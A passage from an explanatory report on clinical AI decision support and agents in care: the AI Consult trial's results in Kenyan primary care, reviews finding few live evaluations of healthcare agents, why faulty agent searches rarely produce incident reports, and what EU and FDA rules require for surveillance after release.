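These are large benefits, but the physicians judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. Outcome data were available for only about 38 per cent of visits. Among those patients, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group reported not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

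### What the randomised trial of AI Consult found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial that measured what happened to patients. In the trial, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

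Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failure.

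The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour AI Consult, probably because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of who provides it, the raw totals are misleading. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. Overall, Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool.

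AI Consult improved the records. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. It cost about 4 US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents, though the share of feverish patients who received antibiotics did not clearly change.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| | Number of alerts |
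|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |

Unlike in the earlier study, nobody added incentives to use the tool. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 232 refusals, the clinician had followed at least part of the advice in at least 484 of them. Experts apparently often objected when a clinician acted on only part of a good warning. Better alerts would therefore help less than getting clinicians to act fully on the ones they already receive.

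Like the review of Sentinel's ratings, this one can't show how often AI Consult displayed green when it should have displayed red. A hospital could find these missed escalations by having clinicians review a random sample of green results, but most of the visits they reviewed would have nothing wrong.

An alert can help an individual patient. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought had a cold. While he was still in the clinic, an alert appeared in a yellow box, recommending a heart check because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard a sound that suggested a heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She believes she would have sent him home without the alert.

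The trial can't show how well the tool handles emergencies, because it excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. It was also too small to detect rare harms. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. They also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These losses are small relative to the whole trial, but not relative to the roughly 100 treatment failures in each group.

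### How little research tests agents in live care

AI Consult is unusual in having been tested in a randomised trial, but it isn't an agent. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to December 2025, counted a system as an agent only if it planned, used tools and corrected itself. Most of the 43 studies it found tested agents in simulations or laboratories, and few tested them in clinical pilots or routine use. The studies rarely measured safety or patients' health.

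A more recent review covers nursing, where many of an agent's handovers would go. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 reports published by 10 September 2026. It counted a system as agentic only if it took several actions towards a goal, changed course in response to new information, and used tools, acted on its surroundings or handed over work as the situation required. Thirteen reports described such a system, eleven did not, and four were unclear. Only two of the thirteen evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care.

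The clinical systems that dealt with patients left decisions to professionals. El Arab and colleagues found no evidence that the systems reduced nurses' total work over an episode of care. An agent that takes a patient's history may save a nurse ten minutes, but the nurse may need as long to check the history and correct mistakes. A study that timed only the history-taking would then wrongly count the ten minutes as saved. Their review excluded preprints and non-English reports, so it may have missed some live evaluations, though probably not enough to change the findings.

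Many agents in the literature also lack functions they would need on a ward. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) examined 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 76 per cent of the systems fully integrated outside knowledge, such as guidelines or databases. But about 92 per cent could not start work in response to an event, and about 98 per cent had no way to detect and correct changes in their performance over time.

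An agent that runs only when asked can't escalate a dangerous potassium result that arrives at 3 a.m. An agent that doesn't check for changes over time may keep using a laboratory code that the hospital abandoned last month. These percentages describe research prototypes, and Vatsal and colleagues counted a function as absent if a paper claimed it without a concrete procedure or evaluation. Commercial products may be better equipped, as may agents built since mid-2025, such as ICUGuardian, which reassesses patients every hour.

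### Why faulty searches rarely lead to incident reports

With so few live studies, hospitals depend partly on staff to report what goes wrong. ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network can help because a fault that occurs once at each of 20 hospitals may look like bad luck to staff at any one of them.

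But people can only report errors they notice. Suppose an agent reads an outdated INR for 1,000 patients on warfarin. As in the earlier example, the advice is still right for 900 of them. Of the other 100, perhaps five bleed. Patients on warfarin sometimes bleed even when their INR is in range, so staff have no particular reason to open the agent's search log. The 1,000 faulty searches might lead to one report or none.

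The same problem affects investigations that begin with harm to a patient. Penda quickly reviewed every case with an adverse event during its first study and found none in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm. That is reassuring about obvious harm from bad advice, but missing warnings are harder to find this way because the reviewer has to work out what the tool should have flagged.

Incident reports also don't show how common a fault is. Five reports could come from 500 uses of an agent or from 500,000. To estimate the rate, a hospital could choose 100 episodes at random and compare each search log with the chart. If a reviewer found no faulty searches, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 3 per cent. The review would take about 17 hours at ten minutes per episode. This method works only if the hospital keeps the logs, and measuring a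 rarer fault would take a much larger sample.

It is also unclear what happens after someone does report an error. El Arab and colleagues found no study that tested how organisations assign responsibility for an AI-related error or put things right for the patient.

### What regulators require and what they advise

Regulators expect manufacturers to keep checking medical devices after release, including software that counts as a device. But only some of the relevant documents are law. Mirto and colleagues describe their status in 2026 as follows:

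| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Binding law | Surveillance after release, and documentation |
| Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group | Not binding | How these duties apply, and how they fit with the EU's AI Act |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final guidance | Planned changes to devices that use AI |
| FDA guidance on lifecycle management | Draft, not binding | Managing AI software throughout its use |

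The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States. Its final guidance sets out recommendations but doesn't have the force of law. In a change control plan, a manufacturer describes in advance how it intends to modify a device and test each modification. It can then make those changes without applying for permission every time.

Such a plan suits a manufacturer that wants to replace the model behind an agent. It is less useful for changes that the manufacturer doesn't make. If a hospital starts storing respiratory rates under a new local code, the agent's searches may return nothing even though nobody has changed the agent. The manufacturer would learn of this only if its surveillance included the agent's searches or if the hospital reported the problem.

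The rules also leave much of the method open. Mirto and colleagues argue that the rules state what evidence regulators expect, but that engineering research on how to produce it remains fragmented. A manufacturer that counts only complaints and injuries could overlook an agent that regularly reads old results or retrieves incomplete records. To detect these failures, it would also need to record the age of the data behind each recommendation and how often the agent's searches missed relevant records. This would require access to hospitals' logs, which contain patients' data, so hospitals and manufacturers would have to agree on who may read them.
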